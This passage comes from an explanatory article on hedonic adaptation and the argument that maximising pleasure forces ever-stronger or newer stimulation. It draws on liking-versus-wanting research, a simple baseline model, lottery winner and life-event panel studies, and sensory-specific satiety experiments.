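# Hedonic adaptation and escalating stimulation when pleasure is maximised

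## Liking, adaptation and the argument for escalation

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a pleasant or unpleasant response to a condition that lasts or repeats. *Hedonic Adaptation to Positive and Negative Experiences* (Lyubomirsky, 2011) gives the examples of the thrill of a new sports car and the gloom after a failed romance, both of which wear off. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied the effect to find out whether lasting happiness is possible. It is also a problem for any person, animal or machine that tries to keep momentary pleasure as high as possible. If every pleasure fades, the same stimulus will give less and less pleasure, and the obvious remedy is a stronger dose or something new. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the usual image for this idea, the hedonic treadmill, in 1971. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for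 Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018), Brickman and Campbell held that only a constant stream of new positive stimuli could keep anyone permanently satisfied.

Whether that follows depends on several separate claims, and on some words that everyday speech uses loosely.

### The vocabulary

Liking is the pleasure a person feels during an experience, such as the taste of ice cream in the mouth. Wanting is the motivation to seek the experience or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, and it took laboratory work to separate them. Wanting can also vary with circumstances. Robinson and Berridge (2024) note in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight but start to crave a cigarette as the landing approaches.

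The first evidence for the split came from rats. Human infants, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can judge liking from facial reactions. In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine, a brain chemical, produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by destroying 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and drinking voluntarily and pursued no reward at all, but they still licked their lips as before when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made the animals pursue food more without showing any more pleasure in it.

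Lip-licking is only a proxy for pleasure, but results from people agree with the findings based on it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting one. In another experiment, cocaine users could press a button for a dose so weak that they felt nothing and took it for salt water, yet they pressed it more than the button that delivered salt water. Robinson and Berridge think most specialists on emotion have given up the view that a loss of dopamine is a loss of pleasure, but they quote prominent addiction researchers who still describe it that way. The distinction between liking and wanting matters for escalation because a person who takes more and more of something may be making up for lost liking, or may want it more.

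Several other terms describe a response that changes with repetition. Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. *Habituation to pain* quotes a 2009 definition that excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles, and separately notes that the response recovers over time. Someone in a new flat stops hearing the clock tick, and hears it again after a week away. Hedonic adaptation is broader because it includes changes in interests, attention and goals. In *Hedonic Adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) give the example of a person who loses the use of their legs and takes up Scrabble instead of tennis. Tolerance means needing a larger dose for the same effect, or getting a smaller effect from the same dose, as when one morning coffee no longer wakes a person up and two do.

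In sensitisation, unlike adaptation, the response grows with repetition. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a disliked roommate who becomes more irritating each week. Robinson and Berridge use the term for a drug effect that grows with use. In their theory of addiction, repeated drug-taking sensitises wanting in vulnerable people, while liking stays the same or declines.

A baseline is the level against which a new stimulus feels good or bad. Frederick and Loewenstein give a worked example whose numbers can be read as hours of sunshine. The baseline starts at three hours a day. Tuesday brings five hours, Wednesday twelve and Thursday four. If the baseline moves halfway towards the previous day's level each day, it reaches six by Friday. Friday's five hours are therefore disappointing, although the same five hours on Tuesday beat the baseline by two.

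### Two ways for a pleasure to fade

A shifted baseline, which moves the curve of feeling against stimulus sideways, is easy to confuse with desensitisation, which flattens the curve. Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the difference with a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. At first he is miserable, and a nine-foot cell seems hardly any better. If his baseline shifts, the seven-foot cell comes to feel neutral, and he would work to gain the extra two feet. If he becomes desensitised instead, the small cell troubles him less, but he also cares less about the difference between the cells and would not bother to ask for the larger one.

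Armenta, Bao and colleagues (2014), in *Is Lasting Change Possible?*, make the same point using flats as an example. A tenant who has adapted to 400 square feet starts to envy the neighbour's 450, while a desensitised tenant would not notice the difference. Armenta and colleagues reserve the term "hedonic adaptation" for the shifted baseline. Frederick and Loewenstein apply it to both processes, and their broader use is more convenient here because both make liking fall.

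A shifted baseline and desensitisation have different consequences for escalation. A shifted baseline keeps small improvements attractive, which step-by-step escalation requires. Desensitised people, according to Frederick and Loewenstein, are typically unmotivated to make any kind of change. A desensitised person who still insisted on the old level of pleasure would need larger steps, since each added unit of stimulus would yield less. Pleasure ratings fall in both cases, but offering the person slightly more and seeing whether they care might distinguish them.

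### The argument in four premises

Escalation is a rise over time in the strength, amount, frequency or novelty of stimulation. The person may raise it, by pouring a second drink, or a supplier may, by sweetening a recipe. The argument that maximising liking leads there has four premises:

1. Liking for a constant stimulus falls.
2. It falls all the way to neutral.
3. A stronger or newer stimulus restores it.
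4. Nothing cheaper, such as a pause, restores it.

Each of these claims can be false, including the claim that liking falls. Frederick and Loewenstein review studies in which men's arousal diminished as they repeatedly viewed the same erotic slides, but also one in which men imagined the same fantasy eighteen times with no decline in arousal. Repetition alone can also make people like some things more, such as photographs of faces or folk music from an unfamiliar country. And a falling rating may partly reflect a change in how people use the scale. Someone who rated last year's holiday a nine may rate an equally enjoyable one a seven because they have since had a better holiday and now reserve the nine for that.

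The claim that liking falls to neutral is much stronger, and early theories of adaptation assumed it. Frederick and Loewenstein object that an average pizza still tastes good. To account for this, they add a constant to the equation for pleasure. The constant is large for pizza and sex but small for things like exam marks, which people judge almost entirely by comparison. Research on life events is also evidence against complete adaptation as a universal rule, since some people's happiness stays changed for years.

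A habituated response recovers at least partly after a pause, so premise 4 is doubtful wherever the fading is habituation. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* predicts that an animal working for the same reward in two sessions separated by a long break should respond more at the start of the second than at the end of the first. It also predicts that rewards should lose their effectiveness faster when they come close together than when they are spread out. A pause may not always be necessary. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting in which it took place, which suggests that the same stimulus might recover some of its force in a different room. ISSEP's *Bored?*, an article from a society for existential psychology, argues that people can counter adaptation without a break or novelty by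 interpreting the same thing differently.

Escalation does not necessarily resemble addiction, although Frederick and Loewenstein suggest a link. They propose that destructive addictions may come partly from the shrinking pleasure of a given dose and partly from the displeasure of stopping, an idea that opponent-process theories develop. But a wine lover can move to more expensive bottles every year and give them up without distress. If Robinson and Berridge are right, addiction can also develop with no fall in liking, so it could occur even if the first premise of the escalation argument is false. A rising dose alone does not establish adaptation or addiction. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that when the stimulus and the response increase together, it is hard to say whether adaptation, sensitisation or neither has occurred.

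### A model with numbers

A small model shows how much depends on the second premise, that liking falls all the way to neutral. Let pleasure in each period be the stimulus minus the baseline:

pleasure = x − b

After each period the baseline moves a fraction *a* of the way towards *k* times the stimulus:

new b = b + a(kx − b)

The parameter *a* sets the speed of adaptation, and *k* sets how complete it is. Frederick and Loewenstein discuss the standard equation, in which *k* = 1 and adaptation is eventually complete, and they used it with *a* = 0.5 for the week of sunshine. Adding *k* allows for partial adaptation. Under a constant stimulus *x*, the baseline settles at *kx*, so a share 1 − *k* of the original pleasure remains permanently, or half of it when *k* = 0.5.

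Suppose someone insists on a pleasure of 10 in every period, with a = 0.2 and a starting baseline of 0. The first period needs a stimulus of 10. With full adaptation, the baseline moves a fifth of the way from 0 to 10, reaching 2, so the second period needs a stimulus of 12. Because the stimulus must always be 10 above the baseline, and the baseline rises by a fifth of that gap each period, the stimulus must rise by 2 every period without limit.

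With half adaptation, the baseline moves towards only half of the stimulus. It rises to 1 after the first period, then to 1.9, then to 2.71, in ever smaller steps. It stops rising at 10, which is half of the stimulus of 20. In general, the stimulus levels off at the target divided by 1 − k.

| Periods since the start | Stimulus needed, k = 1 | k = 0.9 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
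| 1 | 12 | 11.8 | 11 |
| 5 | 20 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 26.5 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 39.9 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 110 | 67.2 | 19.9 |
| Limit | none | 100 | 20 |

In the middle column, where k = 0.9, the escalation levels off at 100, but over the first five periods it is nearly indistinguishable from escalation that never ends. A short study that finds steady escalation therefore does not show that the escalation is unlimited.

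Frederick and Loewenstein's constant for inherently pleasant things has a different effect from partial adaptation. Suppose adaptation is full but the experience carries a fixed pleasure of 4 regardless of the baseline. Only 6 then has to come from the gap between stimulus and baseline, so the stimulus rises by 1.2 a period instead of 2, still without a ceiling. The rise stops only if the fixed pleasure covers the whole target.

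All of this assumes that a given gap between stimulus and baseline feels the same at every level, but people may respond to the ratio instead. That would follow if sensation depends on the logarithm of the physical stimulus, as assumed by the psychologist Harry Helson, whose work in the 1940s lies behind these equations. Suppose a person wants a stimulus twice the baseline, which starts at 10 because a ratio to zero has no meaning. With full adaptation and a = 0.2, the baseline closes a fifth of the gap each period and so grows by 20 per cent. The stimulus has to grow at the same rate, from 20 to 24 to 28.8, and reaches about 767 after twenty periods. No physical supply keeps up with such exponential growth for long. Even half adaptation protects less against escalation than before. A constant stimulus now settles at twice the baseline, so a person content with that ratio can stop there,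 but a person who insists on a ratio of three must raise the stimulus by 10 per cent every period indefinitely.

Real baselines are more complicated than either version. Frederick and Loewenstein cite research suggesting that people adapt faster to improvements than to losses, which would require a separate, larger *a* for improvements. They also mention memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 and judged their circumstances by their old wealth for the rest of their lives. A single high point can apparently keep a baseline high for decades, whereas under the equation its effect would fade.

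A proposal for artificial agents has the same structure. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) suggests that an agent choosing its own goals should pursue expected prediction error, which is roughly the value it would obtain from a goal minus the value it already predicts. Once the prediction is accurate, the difference is zero, and a goal the agent has reached stops attracting it. Gershman links this to hedonic adaptation in people. He also describes a mixed agent that subtracts only a fraction 1 − α of the prediction. A perfectly predicted goal then keeps a fraction α of its value, so 1 − α plays the same role as *k* above. As a goal's value fades, the agent looks for goals it cannot yet achieve, so it escalates through novelty and difficulty without needing a larger dose of anything.

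### When more is worse

The model also makes the questionable assumption that a stronger stimulus always gives more pleasure. In the nineteenth century Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, proposed that pleasure rises with intensity only up to a peak and then falls, through indifference, into displeasure. For example, a dim room is dull, but glare hurts. *Less is more*, a study of visual pleasure, recounts how Daniel Berlyne later extended this Wundt curve from intensity to complexity, and notes that the processes behind it are still not understood. Past the peak, premise 3 fails for strength, and somebody whose pleasure has faded cannot get it back by making the stimulus stronger.

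Sugar is a good test because a liking for sweetness seems as close to universal as any pleasure. In *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019) had 148 young adults sip, spit out and rate water and seven sugar solutions, the strongest about 34 per cent sugar. After excluding two people with erratic ratings, they found that half of the rest most liked a middle sweetness, at about a quarter of the strongest concentration, and were on average neutral about the strongest. Another 18.5 per cent liked the solutions less as they got sweeter. The remaining 31.5 per cent, classed as sweet likers, generally liked them more as they got sweeter, but 22 of these 46 people rated the strongest solution below the second strongest.

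*Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* reports a similar split among 100 people. Average liking rose with each increase in concentration among the 28 who liked the strongest solution. Among the other 72, it peaked at the third of five concentrations and was well below zero at the highest. That average may combine people who prefer a middle sweetness with people who dislike sugar altogether, so the work of Iatridi and colleagues is the better guide to how common a preference for middle sweetness is.

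The evidence on complexity is more divided. *Predictive coding in musical anhedonia* found that listeners' pleasure in rhythms peaked at a middle complexity, and that the peak came at a higher complexity for people who get more reward from music. *Null effect of perceived drum pattern complexity on the experience of groove* found no inverted U between complexity and the urge to move to drum patterns. The second result is only weak evidence against a peak in liking, because an urge to move is different from pleasure.

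The sugar tests show each person's curve at one time, so they don't show whether the peak moves. If it stays at a fixed intensity, a maximiser stops increasing the intensity there and can try only novelty or a pause when the pleasure fades. If it rises as the person gets used to sweeter things, the maximiser can escalate again. Nearly half of Iatridi and colleagues' participants said that they now add less sugar to their drinks and cereal than when they were younger. They may have cut down for their health, but this is not what we would expect if the peak rose steadily.

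## Lottery winners and other life events

Brickman and Campbell, who introduced the hedonic treadmill in 1971, based their account of happiness on a theory of how people judge weights. Helson had argued that how heavy an object feels depends on what the person has lifted before. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, Brickman and Campbell thought people judge a monthly salary the same way. A salary pleases someone if it exceeds their earlier ones, and then it becomes part of the standard for later ones. Brickman and Campbell also included comparisons with other parts of the person's life and with other people, so a pay rise can still disappoint someone whose colleagues earn more.

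They concluded that pleasure was "by its very nature transient" and that the way off the hedonic treadmill was to stop evaluating things altogether. They thought low standards would be a lasting advantage, so the happiest adults would be those who had a moderately unhappy childhood and sometimes remembered it. They also concluded that social policy could not make a population happier, because people would get used to whatever it achieved.

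Schimmack (2026) remarks in *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* that if running on the hedonic treadmill gets people nowhere, they could step off and be just as happy. In the original theory, as Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) describe it in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, people keep running because they wrongly expect the next goal to make them happier. Someone who maximises momentary pleasure has a better reason to keep running, since each improvement does bring a temporary rise. If adaptation were complete, a person who wants to feel a thrill all the time would have to keep escalating, though escalation would not bring anyone lasting contentment.

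Later researchers replaced the neutral resting point with a personal set point, the stable level of happiness to which a person is said to return after events. Lykken and Tellegen, who suggested the term in 1996, estimated from studies of twins that the stable part of well-being is 80 per cent heritable, and wrote that trying to be happier might be "as futile as trying to be taller". But much of well-being is not stable. Luhmann and Intelisano cite a meta-analysis in which stable influences accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction and 42 per cent in feelings, compared with 83 per cent in personality.

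### Twenty-two lottery winners

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, tested the treadmill theory on people whose lives had changed dramatically. They compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. Participants rated their past, present and expected future happiness, and the pleasure they took in everyday activities such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast. These are the group averages, on scales from 0 to 5:

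| Group | Past happiness | Present happiness | Expected future happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The winners were slightly happier than the controls, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. They took significantly less pleasure in everyday activities. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that breakfast would seem dull compared with the thrill of winning a fortune. The accident victims were less happy than the controls. They did not enjoy small things more, although the same reasoning might suggest that they would. They remembered their past as very happy.

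Range-frequency theory, which Luhmann and Intelisano also review, may explain the dull breakfasts. According to the theory, people judge an experience partly by where it falls between the worst and the best they have known. Suppose the worst is 0, breakfast is 6 and the best so far is 10. Breakfast is then 60 per cent of the way up the range, but after a jackpot rated 20 it is only 30 per cent. If pleasure works like this, a single intense experience can make many smaller ones less enjoyable, and anyone trying to maximise pleasure has to account for that loss.

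Psychologists often cited the study as evidence that people adapt to almost anything. Schimmack quotes an influential 1984 review that described paralysed people as no less happy than others, although the study had found them less happy. Diener and colleagues calculated the gap between accident victims and controls as about 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average), which most psychologists would call large. The victims did rate themselves above the middle of the scale, so they were happier than outsiders might expect. Diener and colleagues point out that this is evidence of outsiders' poor predictions, not of adaptation.

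The comparison between winners and controls was too small to settle much. With 22 people in each group, the margin of error runs from winners being about 0.4 standard deviations less happy than controls to about 0.75 happier. A second study found no sign that differences between people who buy lottery tickets and people who don't could explain the results. But the researchers had no measurements from before the win, so nobody knows whether the 22 winners' happiness rose and then faded, which would be adaptation, or never rose at all.

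### The Swedish lottery survey

Forty years later, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018; published in a journal in 2020) avoided most of these problems with a much larger survey. In 2016 Sweden's statistics office sent questionnaires to people who had played in lotteries 5 to 22 years earlier. The letter did not mention lotteries, so that people would not answer with their winnings in mind. The 3,362 respondents, 69 per cent of those surveyed, had won a total of $277 million after tax.

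Some participants had played a subscription lottery. The researchers compared each big winner in this group with up to four players of the same sex and year of birth who had the same number of tickets but won nothing. Other participants had won a scratch-card prize that took them to a television show, where a further draw decided how much they would get. The researchers compared people who had faced the same odds on the show but won different amounts. Chance decided who got more money in both groups, so a difference in well-being years later is good evidence of the money's effect.

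Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the effect grows in proportion, a prize of a million dollars would add about 0.7 points. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000. Answers to a question about happiness rose by 0.016 standard deviations, and scores on a questionnaire about good and bad feelings in the previous two weeks by 0.013, but neither effect differed reliably from zero. Although people who were satisfied with their lives mostly also called themselves happy, Lindqvist and colleagues could rule out that money had affected the two answers equally.

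The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of wearing off. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, the effect was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, if anything larger than average. Only the effect on financial satisfaction shrank with time. Early and late winners may differ in other ways, however. The survey also included nobody who had won in the previous five years, so it would have missed a burst of joy that faded in the first months. The results rule out complete adaptation of life satisfaction, but the lasting effect on feelings may be small or nil.

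The Swedish result for happiness is almost the same as the 1978 Illinois result. Lindqvist and colleagues converted the Illinois difference into the same units and got 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, compared with 0.016 in their Swedish study. The Illinois prizes averaged $1.18 million in 2011 dollars, so Schimmack is wrong to call them modest. If the Swedish estimate holds for sums that large, the prizes would have made the winners happier by about 0.19 standard deviations. A study with 22 people in each group would detect a difference of that size only about one time in ten.

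There is also little evidence that winners seek ever more stimulation. Earlier research on the same Swedish lotteries found that large-prize winners cut their working hours modestly, put much of the money into financial assets and spent it gradually over many years. An American study that Lindqvist and colleagues quote likewise found no "lavish spending sprees". These winners seem to have treated the prize as a supplement to their income, whereas someone chasing a fading thrill would presumably spend faster and faster.

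### Events that fade and conditions that last

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be widowed or disabled, so for most life events the best evidence comes from panel studies. These ask the same people the same questions year after year, and therefore record how satisfied they were before the event. Much of this research uses the German Socio-Economic Panel, which began in 1984.

Even with such data, a return to the old level can be misleading. Diener and colleagues report that Germans became more satisfied around the time of their wedding and then returned to their earlier level. But when other researchers added a matched group of people who stayed unmarried, they found that this group's satisfaction had declined over the same years. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, marriage had apparently kept people permanently above the level they would otherwise have reached. Schimmack adds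 that many German couples live together for years before they marry, so their satisfaction shortly before the wedding already includes the benefit of having a partner. In his analysis, people who had a partner throughout an eight-year period averaged 7.27 out of 10 for life satisfaction, compared with 6.70 for people who had none in that time. Some of that gap may exist because contented people find partners more easily.

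Diener and colleagues report that widows and widowers in the German panel took about eight years to approach their earlier satisfaction and did not quite reach it. Using twenty years of German data, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, could not reject the hypothesis of complete adaptation to widowhood, marriage, divorce, the birth of a child or a layoff. These results need not conflict, because a small remaining loss is hard to tell from none.

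Clark and colleagues did find an exception in unemployment, to which men adapted little. In an earlier study, *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and found that on average people's satisfaction did not fully recover even after they found work again. Schimmack cites later research with better controls that did not find this lasting effect. He concludes that satisfaction stays low while unemployment lasts and rises with a new job, but not above the level of people who never lost theirs. This poses a problem for the treadmill theory, because if people judged their lives only against the recent past, the newly re-employed should be unusually happy.

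*Life Events and Life Satisfaction* (Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues, 2025) examined many events together in 40,121 members of the German panel. People often move in together, marry and have a child in quick succession, so a study of one event may pick up the effects of another. New partners, cohabitation, marriage and childbirth raised life satisfaction, while separation, unemployment and the death of a partner or child lowered it. Krämer told Dolan (2024), in *Happiness and life events*, that the drop after unemployment was relatively small and transient, and suggested that it is now easier to find a new job than it was in the 1990s. This may not contradict Schimmack, because people whose satisfaction recovers because they found work have left unemployment rather than adapted to it.

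Diener and colleagues describe research by Lucas that followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their satisfaction dropped and hardly recovered. Among those with a certified disability of 100 per cent, it was 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level. Schimmack objects that many participants were older people whose health was still getting worse, so they had no stable condition to adapt to.

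He finds it more informative that people born with a mobility disability are more satisfied than people who acquired one later, even decades later. He thinks people measure their lives against ideals, and that those who become disabled as adults formed theirs while they could still walk. Their baseline would then hardly move, like that of the Russian émigrés who kept comparing their lives with their lost fortunes. But the two groups may differ in more than when their disability began.

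Whether people adapt to better housing depends on which kind of satisfaction is measured. Nakazato and Schimmack followed Germans from five years before a move to five years after it. The movers were more satisfied with their new home than with the old one and remained so, but their overall life satisfaction barely changed. Schimmack also describes a randomised experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, in which very poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shacks made of cardboard and tin. The families became more satisfied with both their housing and their quality of life, but after about 28 months only the gain in housing satisfaction remained.

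Schimmack argues that people don't think of their house when they judge their lives as a whole, and that the question about housing better reflects how much they value it. Alternatively, the families may have stopped getting much pleasure from the house but still rated it highly because they knew it was better than a shack. A satisfaction question can't show which explanation is right.

Housing may be a better example of escalation than lottery winnings. Schimmack observes that two-bedroom flats now come with two bathrooms, whereas whole families used to share one, and that people have to work more to afford the higher standard. Builders and other buyers raise that standard, and a household may follow it without having tired of the old one.

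### Feelings and judgments

Most of this research concerns life evaluation, a person's judgment of how their life is going. The escalation argument is about liking, which adapts differently. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people, on four family events and four work events. Feelings and life evaluation changed at different rates after these events, and after the birth of a child they moved in different directions.

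The Swedish winners remained more satisfied with their lives without clearly feeling better from day to day. Life satisfaction and daily emotions may also differ after spinal cord injuries. Diener and colleagues cite a study in which patients reported strong negative emotions one week after the accident, but two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. Their emotions recovered much faster than life satisfaction did in the disability panels, although the injuries and the questions were different.

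Diener and colleagues proposed five revisions to the treadmill theory. Set points are usually positive, not neutral as Brickman and Campbell had assumed. They differ from person to person, and one person can have several, for pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction. Set points can also change, and people differ in how far they adapt to the same event. As evidence of change, Diener and colleagues cite German data in which 24 per cent of people had a significantly different level of satisfaction in the last five years of a 17-year period than in the first five. People also adapted differently to marriage. Many years after marrying, some were still more satisfied than before and others less, and these changes varied almost as much as people's satisfaction had varied to begin with. Average satisfaction can return to its old level even when individuals have changed and have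 adapted to different degrees.

A lasting effect of a particular condition counts against premise 2 of the escalation argument, that liking for a constant stimulus falls all the way to neutral. A positive set point alone does not refute it, because a husband may be cheerful ten years after his wedding even though the marriage no longer improves his mood. Several conditions, from lottery wealth to continuing unemployment, have lasting effects on life evaluation. The evidence on feelings is thinner and more favourable to the premise. Premise 1, that liking falls at all, fits the usual course of satisfaction after a wedding or a move, but the Swedish lottery winners show that a benefit need not shrink over ten or twenty years.

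A person with a positive set point loses less when they stop escalating stimulation. They give up some extra pleasure but still feel good, whereas on the original theory they would return to feeling neutral.

### Why single events are a poor guide to repeated pleasures

Both premises are hard to test with life events, because a life event differs from a repeated pleasure. Lottery winners can spend a jackpot on many different things, so it is not a constant stimulus. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a model of adaptation in which someone who spends a pay rise only on restaurant dinners gets used to it faster than someone who varies the purchases. The Swedish winners' lasting satisfaction is therefore compatible with each pleasure they bought fading quickly.

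Most panels also interview people too rarely, only once a year, although well-being varies most in the first months after an event. Yearly interviews are also too infrequent to track how people respond to a repeated pleasure such as smoking, since someone who smokes a packet a day smokes more than seven thousand cigarettes between interviews.

The few studies of repeated events have mixed results. *Does it Really Feel the Same?* (Luhmann and Eid, 2009) found that life satisfaction in the German panel generally fell further with repeated unemployment, a pattern called sensitisation. People were more satisfied at their second divorce than at their first, and about equally satisfied at their first and second weddings. But weddings are usually years apart, and people who go through such events repeatedly tend to be less satisfied even before the first.

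Above all, people cannot control how strong a life event is or how often it happens. The argument's other two premises, that something stronger or newer restores the pleasure and that nothing easier does, are about what a person can do when a pleasure fades. Someone tiring of a favourite food can take a bigger helping, wait until tomorrow or eat something else, but a lottery winner who has got used to the money cannot arrange to win again, or give the money up for a month to see whether it feels new when it comes back.

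## Eating the same food, and switching to another

People who have had enough of one food often still enjoy a different one. Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist at Oxford, found a cause of this by accident while recording from single brain cells in a monkey. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, a cell in the hypothalamus, a region that helps to control eating, stopped responding to a sweet food once the monkey was full. Rolls then took a peanut out of his pocket, and the cell responded strongly to the sight of it.

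Psychologists call the human version sensory-specific satiety. As a person eats a food, their liking for it falls, while their liking for foods with a different taste, look or texture falls much less. In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981) measured this in 32 students at a laboratory lunch. The students first tasted eight foods, including chicken, walnuts, raisins and white bread, without swallowing them, and rated the taste of each from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each student then received more of one randomly chosen food from the eight than they could finish, and ate until satisfied. The students tasted and rated all eight foods again two minutes and twenty minutes after the meal.

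At two minutes, ratings had dropped by 0.97 points for the food the students had eaten and by 0.27 for the other seven. At twenty minutes, the drops were 0.83 and 0.26. Seven of the eight foods followed this pattern, but the students still found roast beef pleasant after eating all they wanted.

In a second experiment, 24 students ate sausages or cheese on crackers and rated the foods again. Then they got an unexpected second course. Those who got the same food again ate about 330 kilocalories of it on average, while those who got the other food ate about 700. The further a student's liking for a food had fallen, the less of it they ate. Students' ratings of how much of each food they wanted also fell sharply for the food they had just eaten. Wanting and liking therefore fell together, unlike in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction.

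A full stomach can't explain these results, because it should reduce liking for every food about equally. In *Desire over Time*, a review of research on how enjoyment declines, Redden (2015) adds that liking can fall within a couple of minutes, which is too fast for digestion to be the cause, and that the fall depends little on a food's calorie content.

How far liking falls is less clear. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes food as tasting neutral once a person has eaten their fill of it, which would support the second premise of the escalation argument, that liking falls to neutral. But roast beef stayed above neutral, and Smarties, which are sugar-coated chocolates, fell below it. In *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior*, Rolls, Rowe and Rolls (1982) gave 24 teenagers four seven-minute courses of Smarties in their favourite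 colour. By the end, the teenagers rated the taste as unpleasant. They rated the colours they had not been eating as slightly less unpleasant, although every colour tastes the same.

### More variety, larger meals

A new food can restore pleasure without being any stronger than the old one, as it did for the students who moved from sausages to cheese. But they also ate more, as did people in most of the other experiments that varied the courses of a meal. The table combines results from the 1982 experiments with those in Rolls (1995), *Effects of Food Quality, Quantity, and Variety on Intake*, a review by Barbara Rolls, who led the early human studies.

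| What changed from course to course | Extra eaten, compared with one food throughout |
|---|---|
| Four very different foods | 60% more energy |
| Four sandwich fillings | 33% |
| Three yogurts differing in flavour, colour and texture | 20% |
| Three flavours of cream cheese sandwich | 15% |
| Three shapes of pasta | 14% |
| Three yogurts differing only in flavour | no increase |
| Four colours of Smarties | no increase |

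Redden puts the increase for the four-course meal at over 40 per cent, but he may be counting the amount of food while Barbara Rolls is counting the energy in it. The yogurt and cream cheese studies both varied only the flavour, yet their results seem to conflict. This may be because the sandwich flavours (salt, curry, or lemon and saccharin) probably differ more than three fruit yogurts do. The pasta, cream cheese and yogurt studies compared the varied meal with each person's favourite, so people were not eating more just because the varied meal included something they liked better.

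These experiments were small, and later ones have found a more modest effect. *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* (Embling, Pink and colleagues, 2021) combined 39 comparisons from 30 studies and found that variety increased intake by about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers judged the risk of bias to be high and could not explain why the results differed widely between studies. It seems fairly safe to conclude that variety makes people eat more, but the 60 per cent figure should not be taken as typical.

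With variety, someone maximising pleasure can therefore escalate by eating more food rather than stronger food. Manufacturers can also build variety into a single product. *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* suggests that contrasting flavours in one biscuit may help people keep liking it as they eat.

### What habituation predicts

Sensory-specific satiety resembles habituation, the decline in response that reverses after a rest. *Characteristics of Habituation*, a Florida State University course handout, summarises the nine features of habituation that Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed in 1966. Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth feature, habituation that lasts for hours, days or weeks. The features include recovery with rest and faster decline when the stimulus comes more often, and several others are relevant to whether novelty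 can keep pleasure going.

Two effects of switching foods are easy to confuse. Suppose someone eats vanilla ice cream until it no longer tastes of much, and then enjoys a lemon sorbet. The sorbet is still enjoyable because the fading was specific to the vanilla. If the vanilla tastes good again after the sorbet, that is dishabituation, the return of a response to the old stimulus after a different one. A person who can rely only on the first effect needs a supply of different foods. With dishabituation, two foods might be enough, because each would refresh the other. According to *Sensory specific satiety*, a paper on whether this kind of satiety is more than habituation, some researchers think the first effect occurs without the second. Even where dishabituation does occur, it weakens with repetition, so the tenth sorbet would restore less of the vanilla's taste than the first.

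The response also fades faster after several rounds of fading and recovery. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies this to rewards. An animal that works for the same reward in one session a day should lose interest sooner on the fifth day than on the first. Recovery can take longer if the stimulus continues after the response has reached its lowest level. Someone who keeps eating crisps long after they have stopped enjoying them may therefore have to wait longer before crisps taste good again.

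On both lists, responses to weak stimuli habituate faster than responses to strong ones, and on the 2009 list responses to very intense stimuli may not habituate noticeably. If liking works the same way, a maximiser has a second reason to choose something stronger, because the pleasure would last longer as well as start out greater. The evidence from food is mixed. Redden cites a study in which people's liking for spaghetti bolognese dropped more over five meals when they ate a lower-calorie version, but he also cites evidence that people tire faster of foods with a strong sweet or savoury taste.

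Responses to food may not follow the rules for habituation exactly. In an interview with Hetherington (*Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety*, 2020), Barbara Rolls said that sensory-specific satiety is "not simply habituation" because it also reflects a lifetime of learning about foods. *Sensory specific satiety* describes research in which patients with amnesia lost their liking for a food over several meals even though they could not remember having eaten, which is evidence that at least part of the effect is automatic.

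### Months of the same food

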